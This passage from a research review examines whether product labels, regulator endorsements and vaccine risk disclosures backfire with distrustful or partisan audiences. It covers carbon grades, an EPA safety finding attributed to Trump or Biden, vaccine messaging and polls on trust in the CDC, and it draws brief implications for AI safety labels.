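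In the first experiment, 715 Americans chose one of 20 instant meals in an online grocery store. The researchers varied how many products carried a graded label, from none to all of them. They asked about political views weeks later, so that the question could not prompt people to shop in line with their politics. Without labels, liberals chose similar meals to everyone else. As more products were labelled, liberals shifted towards low-carbon meals, and the share of them choosing an A or B product rose from 27% with no labels to 66% with all products labelled. Centrists' choices shifted less, and conservatives' choices did not shift.

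The second experiment made the low-carbon options more expensive and less appealing. Each of 1,233 participants ranked 12 kinds of cut fruit, and the researchers gave that person's favourites the worst carbon grades and the lowest prices. Participants then chose twice, first without labels and then with varying numbers of them. The figures below are the estimated effects of labelling a larger share of the products. Larger numbers mean a stronger shift towards low-carbon food.

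| | Liberals | Centrists | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant meals (715 people) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.009 |
| Cut fruit (1,233 people) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Lenk and colleagues concluded that the labels never backfired. The fruit experiment supports this well, because the estimate for conservatives is positive and only just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06). The result for instant meals is less certain. Its p-value of 0.93 implies a margin of error of about 0.2 on either side of zero, so the data are compatible with a fall among conservatives nearly as large as the rise among liberals. Together, the two experiments show a polarising effect and weaker persuasion, with no sign of a reversal.

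Several differences might explain why the grades did not repel conservatives as the bulb's sticker did. A grade helps shoppers compare meals, whereas "Protect the Environment" was a call to join a cause. Money may also have mattered. Gromet and colleagues let everyone keep their change, while Lenk and colleagues told participants that 15 of them, picked at random, would receive the product they had chosen. A shopper with little chance of getting the meal has less reason to think hard about it. The sample sizes also differed, and small studies are more likely to produce exaggerated effects.

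### Insulation, electricity and solar panels

Forster, Kunreuther and Weber (2021), in *Planet or pocketbook?*, proposed that it matters whether a message gives financial and environmental reasons together. In earlier studies they reviewed, conservatives sometimes turned away from options marked only as good for the environment, but tended not to when the message also promised savings. When given both reasons, people may attend to the one they care about. In the bulb experiment, participants had learned about the savings, but the sticker mentioned only the environment.

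Forster and colleagues tested this with 1,436 American homeowners, who read about insulating and sealing their homes. Every version described the financial benefits. One added that the work would reduce the owner's contribution to climate change, and another appealed to stewardship of the country, cleaner air and independence. Participants then rated how likely they were to do the work within three years. The climate message raised liberals' interest and had no effect on conservatives, while the stewardship message raised interest in both groups. The study measured stated intentions rather than purchases. The researchers picked insulation partly because neighbours cannot see it, so people would have less reason to worry about how it made them look.

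Choosing words to suit conservatives has not been a reliable remedy. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Voit and colleagues (2026) repeated an influential study of environmental appeals framed in terms of conservative values. They found that such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. FORRT also lists a failed 2024 replication of a study in which comparisons with the past had made conservatives more favourable to environmental action. The stewardship result could still be right, since it used different wording and a different decision, but it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a label around it.

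The strongest field evidence of resistance involves household electricity. *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology* (Costa and Kahn, 2010) studied reports that compared a household's electricity use with that of its peers. The reports were two to four times as effective with liberals as with conservatives, who were also more likely to opt out. Scientific American's *Not So Conservative When It Comes to Saving Energy*, which covered an early version of the work, reported that the economists matched records from 80,000 homes with voter registrations and political donations, and that some conservatives responded by using more electricity. These households were reacting to feedback rather than to a product label, but the study measured what people did in their own homes, where their electricity use affected their own bills.

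Other field studies suggest otherwise. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, a review of energy experiments, cites Gillingham and Tsvetanov, who found no political difference in how people responded to a campaign for home energy audits. PsyPost's *Republicans slower to adopt solar panels* reports that Democratic homeowners were about 1.45 times as likely as Republicans to install the panels, but that Republicans responded more strongly as the financial return improved. *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways* (Johnson and Reimer, 2024) studied the choices of 363 people and found that members of both parties weighed the panels' features in much the same way. A political gap in who buys a product does not necessarily mean that the two sides judge it differently, or that a label would widen the gap.

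### "Safe", "responsible" and "ethical" AI

None of these experiments involved AI, so we can only infer what they mean for AI labels. "Safe", "responsible" and "ethical" probably carry different risks. "Safe" describes something most buyers want for themselves, just as they want lower bills. "Responsible" and "ethical" describe the maker's values, and a buyer may wonder whose ethics the label refers to. These two words are closer to "Protect the Environment", so they are more likely to put off people who think the company's values differ from their own. "Safe" could develop the same problem if AI safety became identified with one political party, as concern about carbon emissions did.

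Any such effect should be strongest when the labelled product costs more or does less. If two transcription services have the same price and accuracy, an "ethical AI" seal on one of them will probably drive away few customers, even among people who find it irritating. If the certified service costs a third more, the seal could put off customers who were barely willing to pay the higher price.

Carney's explanation suggests a separate problem that could affect buyers of any politics. Someone who sees "safe" on a chatbot may expect it to refuse more requests or give blander answers. Publishing the chatbot's performance next to the safety result might correct that impression. A better auditor would not, because the buyer already believes the chatbot is safe.

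A developer that wants to know whether its label puts people off would have to observe what they choose. The people who refused the labelled bulb still agreed that it would save them money, so a survey about savings alone would have missed the problem. Buyers could likewise rate a certified AI product as safer and then pick the other one. The carbon grades tentatively suggest that a seal reporting a specific result, such as how often a loan-screening system wrongly rejects applicants, would give buyers something to compare and be less of an appeal to support a cause.

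## A regulator's safety finding under two presidents

A government agency that issues a seal, even one reporting a specific test result, works under a president whom about half the voters opposed. *Nature* lost Trump supporters' trust after it took a side in an election, but a regulator can stay out of elections and still lose trust because of who runs the government. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, tested this with a safety finding that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

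### One finding, two administrations

Citrus greening, an incurable bacterial disease spread by insects, appeared in Florida in 2005, and by 2023 the state's citrus production had fallen by 90%. Spraying trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also prescribe, does not cure them, but the fruit grows larger and less of it drops early. On 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office, the EPA approved the spraying for seven years. A coalition of public interest groups sued in March. The EPA, by then under Biden, defended the approval in court with the evidence from its original report, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the EPA's position to either president's administration.

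In April and May 2024, the researchers used Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, to recruit 5,566 Americans who identified as Democrats. Few participants knew anything about the subject. Everyone read about the disease and the spraying, and the researchers then randomly assigned 40% to a Biden group, 40% to a Trump group and 20% to a control group.

The Biden and Trump groups next read the opponents' arguments that the European Union and Brazil do not allow the spraying, that it could breed bacteria that resist antibiotics, and that exposure could harm people's health. The Trump group then read that "the EPA under the administration of President Donald Trump" had provided evidence that the spraying posed little risk, beside a photo of Trump. The Biden group saw Biden's name and photo instead. Both groups saw the same five statements from the EPA's scientists, one of which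 called streptomycin "practically non-toxic". The control group saw neither the opponents' case nor the EPA's defence.

| | Biden named | Trump named | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want spraying to stay legal | 28.6% | 21.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of a $1 bonus given to a group opposing it | 34.3% | 39.4% | 34.8% |
| Trust in the EPA's evaluation (index, average 0) | +0.56 | −0.55 | not asked |
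| Guess at the share of Democrats in favour | 52% | 34% | 47% |
| Guess at the share of Republicans in favour | 64% | 77% | 66% |
| Value placed on an $8 orange juice gift card | $1.61 | $1.69 | $1.64 |

Naming Trump instead of Biden lowered support for legal spraying by 7.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a 26% reduction, is the same drop relative to a 28.6% baseline. Trust in the EPA's evaluation was 0.37 SD lower in the Trump group. That is less than half the drop Zhang found in Trump supporters' opinion of how informed *Nature*'s editors were, but Zhang compared an endorsement with no endorsement, while this experiment compared two presidents.

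The donations went to the United States Public Interest Research Group, a nonpartisan organisation that had joined the lawsuit. Participants in the Trump group gave it about five cents more, a difference of 0.13 SD that came mostly from women. The sample was younger than Democrats nationally and had more university graduates. When the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, the gaps in support and trust remained, but the donation gap shrank to 3.7 cents and became less certain (p = 0.07).

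The EPA's reputation does not seem to explain the result. Half the participants in the two groups read about "the relevant regulatory agency" instead of the EPA, and the president's name made about as much difference to them as to those who read about the EPA.

All the participants were Democrats because Prolific did not have enough Republicans for a study of this size. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Republicans would distrust a finding defended under Biden, or whether naming a president widens the actual gap between the parties. It does show that Democrats expected a wider gap when Trump was named. They guessed that Republican support would exceed Democratic support by about 42 points, compared with about 12 when Biden was named. Republicans might well react the same way to Biden's name, since Alabrese and colleagues found that respondents in both parties gave lower ratings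 to scientists from the other side, but nobody appears to have run the experiment with Republicans. The IDEAS catalogue of economics research lists Burnitt and colleagues' study only as a working paper.

### Whether the distrust was reasonable

Burnitt and colleagues argue that the president's party should not affect how people see an expert agency's findings, particularly when the evidence is the same. But participants could not check the evidence, because they read only the agency's short claims about its own work, such as that it had "thoroughly evaluated" the risks. A reader who suspects that Trump's appointees would approve an unsafe pesticide more readily than Biden's has a reason to give the same claims less weight under Trump.

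The updating rule for endorsements gives a rough measure of the difference. If support for the spraying reflects belief that it is safe, the odds were 0.40 in the Biden group and 0.27 in the Trump group. Both groups started from the same information, so the EPA's defence had a likelihood ratio about one and a half times as high with Biden's name on it.

Some doubt was reasonable under either president. The EPA's report had rated the risk of adding to antibiotic resistance as "medium", but none of the five statements mentioned this rating. A federal appeals court had also cancelled the approval before the survey, on 13 December 2023, and sent it back to the agency (Judge Bress, *Migrant Clinicians Network v. USEPA*, 2023). According to ELR's *Migrant Clinicians Network v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), the court accepted the EPA's assessment of antibiotic resistance but found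 its assessment of the risk to pollinators incomplete.

The survey told participants that the spraying "was permitted to continue as of December 2023", and almost 90% of those asked said it was still going on. The Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the groups that sued, explains in *Migrant Clinicians Network et al. v. U.S. EPA et al. (Streptomycin)* that the ruling means nobody may lawfully sell streptomycin for use on citrus. Both groups of participants read the same outdated statement, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But participants who doubted that the EPA had thoroughly evaluated the ecological risks were partly right, whichever president they had read about.

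### What the control group can and cannot show

Support for legal spraying was 18 points lower in the Biden group than in the control group, even though the Biden group had read a defence by an agency under their own party's president. The control group had read about neither the risks nor the defence, so the gap combines the effect of learning about a risk with the effect of official reassurance. The reassurance did not undo the damage from the disclosed risk, but this comparison does not show that the reassurance itself backfired.

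The experiment could not separate the two effects because no group read the opponents' case without a reply. If 15% of such a group had wanted spraying to stay legal, the EPA's defence would have raised support under both presidents, and more under Biden. If 25% had, the defence would have helped with Biden's name on it and backfired with Trump's. If 35% had, it would have backfired under both. The data fit all three possibilities. There was also no group that read the EPA's defence without a president's name, so it is unclear how much of the 7.5-point gap came from distrust of Trump and how much from trust in Biden.

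Donations followed a different pattern. The Biden group gave almost exactly as much as the control group, and the Trump group gave more than either. Burnitt and colleagues suggest that, once real money was involved, having their own party in charge largely cancelled participants' worries about health. But the control group gave away a third of the bonus without reading any argument against spraying. Much of the giving may have been ordinary generosity towards a group that works on public health, which would make donations an imprecise measure of opposition.

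In October 2025, Burnitt and colleagues registered plans for a smaller study of about 1,050 Democrats. It adds a group that reads nothing about citrus, and it asks everyone beforehand how much they trust several federal agencies. A later survey, disguised as a test of political knowledge, asks how much confidence they have in the EPA, NASA and the postal service. This could reveal endorser backfire, which the original experiment could not detect because it asked only about trust in one evaluation and did not ask the control group those questions. The new design still has no group that reads only about the risks. The registry entry includes no results.

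### Distrust without a change in shopping

Three days after the first survey, the researchers invited participants who at least sometimes drank orange juice to a second, seemingly unrelated survey. It carried the University of Florida's name instead of the University of Warwick's and asked about grocery brands. Participants chose between an $8 gift card for orange juice and various amounts of cash, and the researchers honoured one of these choices to give people a reason to answer truthfully. The 4,000 people who finished valued the card at about $1.65 on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

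This was a fairly precise null result. The 95% confidence interval excludes a drop of more than 4.7 cents, or about 3% of the card's value, in the Trump group compared with the Biden group. Participants in the Trump group trusted the safety finding less and paid more to oppose it, but they wanted orange juice just as much.

One reason may be that drinking less juice does little about the main danger they had read about, resistant bacteria that threaten everyone, because one household barely changes how much antibiotic farmers spray. A donation to a group that wants to ban the spraying addresses the problem more directly. People who distrust a regulator may therefore ask for stricter rules before they stop buying the product.

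Habit may also matter. Occasional juice drinkers valued the card 7 cents less in the Trump group than in the Biden group, while frequent drinkers valued it 25 cents more. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the gap between them was only weakly significant (p = 0.084). In the January 2025 version of the paper, Burnitt and colleagues attributed this pattern to some customers changing what they buy more readily than others. In their April revision, they are more cautious and note that frequent drinkers might have more reason to worry because they consume more of the juice.

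The gift card may also have been a poor measure of any kind of worry. Learning about the risks had a large effect on opinions of the policy. In a random 15% of the sample, people who had read about the risks also said they were less likely to buy citrus products in the coming month, by 7 points out of 100 in the Trump group and 10 in the Biden group. But three days later, people who had read about the risks valued the card about as highly as people who had never heard of them. If learning about the risks didn't noticeably change how people valued the card, the president's name was unlikely to do so.

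This is the reverse of the light bulb experiment, where shoppers refused a product whose benefits they accepted. Someone who distrusts the agency that cleared a chatbot might likewise keep using it every day while voting for a candidate who promises to ban it, so the loss of trust would not appear in sales figures.

### Why a regulator cannot easily hide its president

A federal agency cannot choose which president it serves under, and even if its announcements never mention the president, news coverage often will. Burnitt and colleagues searched Fox News, CNN and MSNBC transcripts from 2009 to 2024 for the 20 agencies the channels mentioned most, and grouped the mentions by agency, programme and date. Of the 33,260 groups that mentioned a regulation, 37% also named a current or previous presidential administration, compared with 25% of the groups that mentioned no regulation.

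The researchers say the two mentions came within 15 seconds of each other, but they seem to have pooled each programme's snippets before counting, so some pairs may have been further apart. The data also cannot show whether viewers thought the president had influenced the rule.

How often programmes named an administration varied widely by agency, from 53% of cases for the EPA to 31% for the Food and Drug Administration and 16% for the Federal Trade Commission. The difference between legally independent agencies (34%) and executive ones (40%) was smaller. A regulator that handles less contested subjects may attract less partisan attention, but it can lose that advantage when its subject becomes an election issue. The federal centre that tests AI models is exposed in the same way, since it also works under an administration.

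Critics and agencies also link EPA decisions to the president in office. A scientist at the conservation group Center for Biological Diversity blamed the streptomycin approval on "Trump appointees" and called on Biden to reverse it. The Union of Concerned Scientists used the headline *Trump Administration EPA Approves Use of Toxic Pesticide and Medically Important Antibiotic*. During Trump's second term, an EPA spokesperson defending other pesticides told the news site WhoWhatWhy what "the Trump EPA" had and had not approved, and added that "the Biden EPA" had made the scientific ruling behind the agency's position.

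Citing the other party's administration may defend a safety finding better than not mentioning the president. Young and de-Wit found that biased sources persuaded more when they spoke against their own side, and agreement between two rival administrations should be harder to dismiss as politics than a statement from either one. The EPA defended the spraying under both Trump and Biden, but each participant in Burnitt and colleagues' study read about only one president. A third version that mentioned both would have tested whether agreement across parties restores trust.

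Giving the president more control over an agency is unlikely to help. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Feinstein's *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (2025) found that people did not see agencies under presidential control as more accountable than politically insulated ones, though some judges and legal scholars argue that such control makes agencies more accountable to the public. Feinstein's earlier experiments, in *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024), found that giving decisions to insulated experts made agencies seem more legitimate, while more presidential involvement did not. These experiments concerned agencies in general, so they do not show that insulation would have closed the gap over citrus. The public does seem to prefer insulation, though. The Program for Public Consultation's *Public Opposes Expanding Presidential Power to Control Independent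 Agencies, Block Federal Spending* reports that 65% to 69% of respondents opposed putting seven independent agencies under direct presidential control.

An agency may be able to win back some trust without a change in its legal status. Briscese and Grignani (2024), in *Restoring Trust in Public Institutions*, ran an experiment on the EPA in August 2024, when the presidential campaign had made the agency a target. They asked Americans from a nationally representative panel about their local air quality and offered some of them a link to the EPA's online tracker. They asked others where their regional EPA office was and offered a link to the answer. People with the air-quality link were more likely than those with the office link to say that the EPA improved their lives and was free of political influence. Both links made it equally easy to look something up, so the usefulness of the information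 probably made the difference.

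## Strong reassurance and candid disclosure about vaccines

A regulator can choose how firmly to word a reassurance and how many drawbacks to mention. Researchers have tested both choices on vaccines, where most people have to rely on what officials or companies say about small risks.

### Firm and mild denials of risk

In 2012, Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse published two experiments in the journal *Health Psychology* on firm wording. According to BPS Research Digest, a blog of the British Psychological Society, 115 people in the first experiment imagined that a paediatrician had advised vaccinating their eight-month-old baby against an invented disease. They read anti-vaccine statements that seemed to come from the internet, such as a claim that multiple vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system. Half then read firm denials, such as "there is no evidence" that this happens, and half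 read milder ones, such as "there is only sporadic evidence".

People who read the firm denials thought the vaccine riskier, and were less inclined to vaccinate, than people who read the mild ones. In the second experiment, 119 people read replies from either a drug company or a government health department. Firm denials again did worse than mild ones when they came from the company, but not when they came from the department. Both results were stronger among people who favoured complementary medicine.

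If participants were split evenly, only about 30 people in the second experiment read each combination of speaker and wording, so the finding needs support from larger studies. Participants were also deciding about an imaginary child and an invented disease.

Betsch and Sachse suggested two explanations. An absolute denial may attract attention and so remind people that there is a risk to think about. Alternatively, people who disagree with a claim may look for arguments against it, and look harder the more strongly it is stated. The first explanation does not easily explain the difference between speakers, because the same words should attract as much attention when a health department uses them. The second could, because people probably argue more with a speaker they distrust.

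The updating rule for endorsements offers another explanation, which doesn't assume that listeners are alarmed or stubborn. Suppose a dishonest speaker always says there is no evidence of harm. An honest speaker says this for 60% of safe vaccines and never for unsafe ones. The honest speaker reports "sporadic evidence" for the other 40% of safe vaccines and for 10% of unsafe ones, and admits a clear risk for the other 90% of unsafe ones. The table shows how beliefs change for a listener who starts out 50% sure that the vaccine is safe.

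| Invented example | Distrusted speaker | Trusted speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the speaker is honest | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of "no evidence" | 1.15 | 6.4 |
| Belief that the vaccine is safe after "no evidence" | 53% | 86% |
| Likelihood ratio of "sporadic evidence" | 4 | 4 |
| Belief that the vaccine is safe after "sporadic evidence" | 80% | 80% |

As in the second experiment, the firm denial works better from the trusted speaker and the mild denial works better from the distrusted one. Only an honest speaker would concede that there is some evidence, so a distrusted speaker is more convincing when making that concession than when denying the risk firmly. The same reasoning applies to the suspicious five-star reviews in Bhui and Gershman's work.

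In this example, even the distrusted firm denial leaves the listener slightly more confident than before. Betsch and Sachse's participants all read either firm or mild replies, so the experiments cannot show whether a firm denial is worse than silence, which would be a message backfire, or only less persuasive than a mild one. Betsch and Sachse recommended "moderate rather than extreme formulations", especially for organisations that do not know how much the public trusts them. Their advice holds in either case for a speaker who has to say something.

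### Open disclosure of drawbacks

Health officials can go beyond admitting some evidence of risk and tell people everything that is wrong with a vaccine. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested that policy in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, a study of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes with publicly registered plans. Some participants read an open account of a vaccine's good or bad features, while others read a vague, reassuring message.

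Open disclosure of a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* goes further and reports that vague messages reduced willingness too. Michael Bang Petersen explains there that vague messages make people feel that someone may be misleading them. He adds that when hesitancy is based on a stated drawback, health authorities can at least respond with reasons.

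The fall in acceptance was a reasonable response to learning of a drawback. But a health authority that discloses a drawback during a pandemic lowers vaccine acceptance immediately, and may not benefit from its candor until it next needs people to believe it.

A British experiment found that candour does not necessarily reduce vaccine acceptance. According to The Communication Initiative's *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence*, University of Cambridge researchers showed 2,928 adults one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. A persuasive version, adapted from the National Health Service website, described the vaccines as safe and effective. A balanced version presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave figures for effectiveness and side effects, and acknowledged uncertainty. A third version added only a few balanced sentences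 to the persuasive text.

People who read the balanced message were as willing to take the vaccine as those who read the persuasive one, and trusted the information and its producers about equally. But people who started out neutral or negative trusted the balanced message more. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,034 people, using messages about a new nuclear power station. This time the balanced message produced more trust overall, while the persuasive one produced more support for the station. Balance looks like the better choice for an organisation trying to reach sceptics, unless it needs their agreement immediately.

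### Benefits beside harms

Petersen's team and the Cambridge researchers may have found different effects on acceptance because the balanced message described the vaccine's benefits as well as its side effects. Studies of *fact boxes* support this explanation. A fact box is a short table that compares outcomes for people with and without a treatment, such as how many catch the disease and how many get a fever.

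*How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* reports two experiments, with 430 and 541 Americans, that used an invented disease so the researchers could change the numbers freely. In the experiment with 430 people, the vaccine prevented 20%, 81% or 100% of infections, and either 16.8% or 33.6% of vaccinated people got a fever afterward. The rates of other mild side effects were also twice as high in one version as in the other.

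Participants judged a vaccine less risky and were more willing to take it when it prevented more infections, even though its side effects were the same. Doubling the side effects raised perceived risk with borderline significance (p = 0.05) and did not measurably reduce willingness. In the larger experiment, it also reduced willingness. When the researchers left out the benefits, people thought the vaccine riskier than when the box reported complete protection. A document that lists only a product's harms may therefore make it look worse than a full account would.

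These experiments did not measure trust. The main analysis also left out the roughly one in four participants who failed a comprehension test on the box. When they were included, side effects no longer had a significant effect on perceived risk in the smaller experiment, so some readers probably missed the numbers.

Rebitschek, Ellermann and colleagues (2022) worked with Germany's national public health institute on boxes about the COVID-19 vaccines, described in *Fact boxes that inform individual decisions*. People who were undecided or sceptical knew more and thought better of vaccination after reading a simple box. The surveys suggest that the boxes helped because many people's doubts were about the evidence. When asked why they might refuse, between 28% and 52% of doubtful respondents, depending on age, mentioned insufficient research or uncertainty about whether the vaccine was safe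 and effective, while between 11% and 21% mentioned distrust of policies or of the vaccine. A table of results can address doubts about the research, but it may do little to persuade someone who thinks the authorities are lying.

### Raw reports and overstated doubt

More disclosure is not always better. The United States runs a public database called the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which anyone can report a suspected vaccine injury, whether or not the vaccine caused it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's main public health agency, created it. The Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used* summarises a 2016 study by Laura Scherer and colleagues, who hoped that showing people this data would increase their trust.

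All 1,259 participants read the CDC's standard leaflet on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. One group read nothing else. A second group also learned how VAERS works and that it had received reports of 24 disabilities and 7 deaths out of about 10 million vaccinations. A third group read all of this and then the individual reports.

Of the people who saw only the leaflet, 73% said they would give the vaccine to a 12-year-old, compared with 78% of those who also saw the totals and 61% of those who read the reports. Trust in the CDC also rose slightly with the totals and fell with the reports. With about 420 people in each group, the five-point rise in acceptance could be due to chance, but the 17-point drop from the totals to the reports is too large for that.

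People who read the reports became less willing to vaccinate, even though they mostly did not believe the reports. The most common answer, given by 40.5%, was that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths, and only 2.2% thought it had caused all of them. Scherer said in Healio's *Access to detailed VAERS reports reduces vaccine acceptance* (2016) that stories about harm can influence people who "don't completely believe them".

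The researchers considered whether people had interpreted the reports to fit their existing opinions, but the effects did not vary with people's views of vaccines. They thought it more likely that the stories made injuries vivid, or that the medical jargon left readers unsure. The totals let readers compare the seven deaths with 10 million vaccinations, while each report described one person's illness. Companies that document AI risks face a similar choice between publishing failure rates and describing individual failures.

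Disclosure can also lower trust when it exaggerates doubt. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that in 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine advocate, had the CDC change its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had stated that there was no link. The new text called that "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out a link, although a large body of research has found none.

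*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, 2026) reports a test of both versions on nearly 3,000 Americans. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), readers of the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated themselves. They also trusted the CDC less and were more open to conspiracy theories.

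Here an admission of uncertainty lowered trust, the opposite of what Petersen and colleagues found. This is probably because Petersen's participants read about drawbacks the vaccines might really have, while the CDC's new text raised a doubt that the research does not support. The Copenhagen researchers said they were not arguing against openness, and that authorities should describe uncertainty in proportion to the evidence as a whole. The result does not contradict Betsch and Sachse's advice either, because "only sporadic evidence" still reassures readers, while "not ruled out" warns them.

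### Who vouches for the vaccine

In Betsch and Sachse's experiment, both the wording and the speaker mattered. Other researchers have kept the wording fixed and changed only who stood behind the vaccine. *Perceived COVID-19 risk is attenuated by ingroup trust* (Cruwys, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 216 Australians in August 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had results from its final trials. Participants imagined Australia's chief medical officer announcing a vaccine that was 85% effective and carried a 2% risk of serious side effects. Some read that Australian scientists had developed it and that "our" experts found the risk acceptable. Others read the same about French scientists and experts, and a control group read a version that mentioned no nationality.

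People trusted the Australian scientists more than the French ones (p < 0.001). Those with more trust saw less risk in the vaccine and were more willing to sign up for it. To estimate how much nationality reduced perceived risk through trust, the researchers multiplied the effect of nationality on trust by the link between trust and perceived risk (0.53 × −0.23 = −0.12), and the result was statistically significant. They concluded that people were more willing to take a vaccine from their own group.

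In the direct comparison, perceived risk and reluctance were only 0.09 lower in the Australian group than in the French group, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.565). Changing the developer's nationality clearly changed trust but did not measurably change acceptance. The link between trust and acceptance is only a correlation, since the researchers randomly assigned nationality but not trust.

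With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The chief medical officer's approval, which everyone read, may also have reassured people enough that the scientists' nationality hardly mattered. The French scientists did not drive people away. The control group answered much like people who read about Australian scientists, perhaps because Australians hearing from their own medical officer assumed the vaccine was Australian.

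Political leaders may have more influence. *Perceptions and attitudes towards Covid-19 vaccines* describes American experiments in which vaccine acceptance depended partly on statements by the president and Anthony Fauci, his chief medical adviser. *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* cites a study in which publicising Donald Trump's support for vaccination raised vaccination rates. His support may have been more persuasive because people who doubted vaccines did not expect it, as in Young and de-Wit's experiment.

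### Trust in the CDC after its leadership changed

Replacing an endorser's leaders is a bigger change than changing the developer's nationality. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Kennedy health secretary. Two sets of polls tracked trust in the CDC by party. KFF, a nonprofit health research organisation, asked whether people trusted the agency to provide reliable vaccine information, while Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation asked whether they trusted its health recommendations in general.

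| Share who trust the CDC | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, September 2023 | 88% | 40% | +48 |
| KFF, April 2025 | 70% | 51% | +19 |
| KFF, January 2026 | 55% | 43% | +12 |
| Harvard, spring 2025 | 92% | 63% | +29 |
| Harvard, spring 2026 | 34% | 67% | −33 |

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* reports that the partisan gap in trust reversed in the Harvard polls. In KFF's polls, the Democrats' lead shrank to a quarter of its former size, but they still trusted the agency on vaccines more than Republicans did. The results may differ because the polls asked different questions. A Republican who likes the new leaders' advice on diet might still doubt what any federal agency says about vaccines.

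Republicans' gain in trust did not offset Democrats' loss. In the Harvard polls, Democrats' trust fell by 58 points while Republicans' rose by 4, and overall trust dropped from 77% to 50%. In KFF's polls, most of the Republican gain of 2025 had disappeared by January 2026, although the eight-point decline is within the polls' margins of error. Gallup asked a different question in September 2026 and also found a low point. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that only 26% of Americans said the CDC was doing an excellent or good job, compared with 66% in 2003.

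Republicans' trust in the CDC has recovered only a little of what it lost. In March 2020, 90% of them trusted it for information about the coronavirus, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*. By September 2023, only 40% trusted it for information about vaccines. That figure had risen to 51% by April 2025, under leaders they liked, but their trust in those leaders did not fully extend to the agency. That month, 74% trusted Trump and 73% trusted Kennedy for information about vaccines.

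These polls cannot separate the effect of who ran the agency from the effect of what it did. The EPA experiment kept the finding the same under both presidents, whereas the CDC changed its advice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the government cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 to 11. KFF (2026) found that among people who had heard about the January change, 53% said it made them trust the federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Among Democrats who had heard about it, 80% said it made them trust the agencies less.

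The timing suggests that leadership had its own effect on trust. Democrats' trust stayed high throughout Joe Biden's presidency but had dropped to 70% by April 2025, months before the vaccine schedule changed. The administration had already begun overhauling the health agencies by then, so Democrats were not reacting only to who the leaders were. In *One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 68% thought that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced the agencies' recommendations too much, a concern about both the leaders and the agencies' actions.

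### What lost trust did to vaccine confidence

People's opinion of the vaccines changed much less than their opinion of the CDC. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the share of adults who trusted the CDC on vaccines fell from 59% to 47%. Over the same period, the share confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was safe went from 83% to 81%, although the later question asked specifically about safety for children. In the Harvard polls, the share who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57%, still above the 54% recorded in 2019. Confidence in established vaccines evidently does not depend on one agency's word, much as opinions of Trump and Biden did not depend on *Nature*'s.

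New advice may be more vulnerable to criticism. Lee's *The effects of social media criticism against public health institutions on trust* reports two experiments with 6,800 Americans on criticism of the CDC and a smaller federal health agency. A single critical post lowered trust. A reply from the institution restored only part of the lost trust, and the remaining loss made people less willing to follow the health recommendation in the experiment. Attacks on the agencies' integrity caused far more anger than other criticism and made people more willing to engage with the posts.

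People who stopped trusting the CDC could also turn to other sources. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 66% trusted recommendations from their state health agency and 70% trusted those from their local one. A 2025 KFF poll found that 83% trusted their own doctor on vaccines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that the public was more likely to follow the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, than the CDC on vaccine safety. The association had publicly rejected the CDC's new text on autism. If only one body certifies an AI system, people who distrust that body would have no comparable alternative.

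## Labels and expert consensus that did not backfire

While trust in the CDC fell, most Americans kept their confidence in established vaccines. Similarly, in experiments on corrections, warning labels and statements of scientific agreement, people who distrusted or disagreed with the source often believed the message less than others did, but seeing it seldom made their beliefs less accurate. Most of these experiments measured whether people believed a factual message, and several were far larger than the experiments on light bulbs or vaccine denials.

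### The backfire effect in corrections

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported the best-known evidence that facts can strengthen a false belief. Students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles that quoted a politician's misleading claim. Some randomly chosen students also read a paragraph correcting the claim. All the students then rated how much they agreed with the claim.

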